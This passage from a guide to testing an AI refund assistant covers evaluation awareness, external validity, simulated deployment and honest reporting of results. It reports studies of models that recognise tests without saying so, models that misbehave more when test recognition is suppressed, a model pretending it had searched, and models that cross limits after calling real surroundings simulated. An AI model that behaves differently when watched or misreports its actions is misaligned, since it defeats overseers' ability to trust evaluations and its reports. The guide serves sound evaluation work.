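| Before the changes | 80% | 80% |
| After the changes | 96% | 86% |
| Gain | 16 points | 6 points |

The earlier assistant scores the same on both sets, so the fresh scenarios are probably not harder. The smaller gain, on the fresh scenarios, is therefore the better estimate of how much the changes will help with new requests. Fifty scenarios in each set are too few to measure the difference between the gains well, so the team needs more fresh ones. If the team had run only the new assistant, it could not have told whether the lower score came from tuning or from harder scenarios.

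### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and the result is then a less reliable guide to how it behaves with customers.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests (413) and real use (333). It measured how often a model gave a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% to 89%, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound on how well models detect tests unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

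A study at OpenAI compared what a model can recognize with what it mentions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in tests and in real conversations. They asked separate copies of the model to classify the transcripts, and searched the original reasoning for statements that it was being tested:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
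|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests of secret scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests of cheating on a task | 100% | 1.20% |

The separate copies often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In the cheating tests, they recognized every transcript as a test, but the original reasoning mentioned a test in only about one in 80. A team therefore cannot assume that a test looked real because the model's reasoning didn't mention one. This doesn't prove that the model noticed the test in the other runs, because recognizing a finished transcript on request is a different task.

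Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between tests and real use inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference to score other prompts. At the best point in each model, this score separated test questions from real chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The score barely predicted which answers contained such a sign, with correlations below 0.19. The score is a rough measure, so the weak correlation does not show that the models were hiding anything.

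Anthropic used internal measurements to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, was aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the company's findings, reports that in one group of tests, 6.5% of the model's turns showed internal signs of this awareness that the output did not mention. Another 0.3% showed both internal and written signs, 0.8% showed only written signs, and 9.4% were unclear. A search of the written output would have missed most of the turns with internal signs.

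### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognizing a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its good results.

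*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

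A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks outside systems only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the test overstates the danger in real use. The institute has not yet determined whether this is the case, and points out that other models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing something out of bounds.

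Some evaluators now draw weaker conclusions when a model often mentions the test. Apollo Research found such comments in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized all three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

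In the shop's scenarios, the likely clues that it is a test are customers called "Test User", order numbers that run from 1 to 202, and a database in which every order was placed in the same week. The team can remove these, then mix test transcripts with real ones from the same model and ask the model to sort them. If it does no better than chance, the scenarios probably look realistic enough. If it can still tell them apart, it could refer real customers to staff less reliably than it did in the tests.

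### Comparing test results with real use

A test has external validity if its results also hold in real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical, including the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks. It notes that the EU's code of practice requires both external validity and reproducibility.

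In a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST (2025) tested the same applications in three ways. Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used them for realistic purposes, such as planning a meal that fitted their own diet. Annotators then rated the conversations, and NIST turned the ratings into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

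NIST's overall scores draw on different questions for each kind of test. The table therefore averages only the five annotator questions that all three have in common:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but each application's results can be read separately. The travel planner looked safer with the fixed prompts than when people used it, while the meal planner looked much riskier. The travel planner had only five fixed prompts and the meal planner eight, so a single bad answer could change a score considerably. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that a few fixed prompts can mislead than that larger sets do.

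Williams and colleagues tested predictions of how a model would misbehave after release on a much larger scale, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and the researchers counted them again in real use after the model's release.

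Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and any forecast that got those broad differences right would correlate well. A harder test is to compare the method with the simple guess that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the method came closer than that guess in 11 of 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better.

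The method was more useful when rates had changed. It beat the simple guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team that copies this method should therefore make its tools and data realistic before addressing changes in what customers ask.

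Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public ones instead. In Williams and colleagues' tests, predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

The shop can use the same method on its own conversations before a release. It can cut off last month's refund conversations just before the assistant's first tool call, run the new version from there on a copy of the database, and check what it does. This covers requests that nobody thought to write down as scenarios, but it will still miss most very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

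Some failures will appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. The shop's investigation began when a customer questioned a refund, so searching for messages in which customers object is an obvious place to start.

### The case for fixed sets

Despite these limits, a team still needs fixed scenarios, because they give the versions before and after a fix the same requests. Real conversations are poor at showing whether a particular fix stopped a particular failure, which is what the shop first set out to learn. Customers will not send the same request before and after the fix, so if the pass rate rises, the requests may simply have become easier.

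The fixed set also lets the team test dangerous cases without waiting for them to happen. Only 1% of the shop's conversations concern refunds above $200, and attacks may be even rarer. The team can include as many of both as it likes, and no customer loses money if the assistant fails a test. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping traditional tests alongside their own method for the same reason.

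A failure on a fixed scenario is useful even if the test set does not represent real customers. If the assistant refunds $340 to someone pretending to be the store manager, the team has found a fault and does not need to know how common such customers are. Contamination and tuning usually make a system look better than it is, so they matter more to a team trying to prove its assistant is good than to one trying to catch regressions.

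The best objection is that these distortions may affect the two versions differently. A newer model may have seen more of the test items or be better at recognizing a test. When OpenAI simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehavior flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. This is reassuring, though the models may have recognized a test in some of the remaining runs without mentioning it.

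A team that changes only its refund tool avoids most of this problem, because it tests the same model both times. When a team changes the model, it should add new scenarios and a sample of real conversations to the fixed set.

### Rewriting a claim about the refund assistant

Suppose the shop's manager writes in a report to the company's directors, "Our AI assistant is safe and never issues unauthorized refunds." The tests covered only refunds, so they do not support the word "safe". A limited number of clean runs does not support "never" either, because that word covers every future conversation. The sentence also has no version or date, so it would appear to cover next year's model.

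The team could replace it with this:

"Since build 5.9.3, the refund tool has refused to pay a customer more than $200 in one conversation without staff approval. On November 3, 2026, we ran the assistant 450 times on English-language requests that needed approval. It made no unauthorized payment and referred the case to staff in 446 runs. We have not tested other languages, conversations of more than 20 messages, or customers who spread a return over several conversations. We will repeat the tests before we change the model, the system prompt or the tools."

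The first sentence describes code, so it can safely cover more than the tested scenarios. The referral rate may be different for real customers. The directors can also ask about the four missed referrals, since each of those customers would have waited for a refund that nobody at the returns desk knew about.
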